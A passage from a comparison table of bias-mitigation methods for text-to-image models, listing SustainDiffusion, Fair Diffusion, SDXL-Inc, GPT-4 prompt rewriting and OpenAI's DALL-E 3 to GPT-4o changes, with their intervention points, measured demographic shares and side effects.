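| SustainDiffusion | Sampling settings and prompt | Not published | Not published | Slightly higher detection score | Unknown |
| Fair Diffusion | Model internals | Not counted, but skin tones became more even in high-status jobs | Not counted | Not compared here | High where the skew already favours dark skin |
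| SDXL-Inc | Model weights and training | Close to target | Probably close to target, but labels unreliable | Not measured | Low for shares, but inherits uniform faces |
| Random group inserted after a check by GPT-4 | Prompt and a language model | Close to target | Probably close to target, but labels unreliable | Not measured | Moderate for historical prompts |
| OpenAI's changes between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o | Developer only | 0% to 19% | 2% to 5% (Middle Eastern) | Not compared by group | Low in OpenAI's own test |
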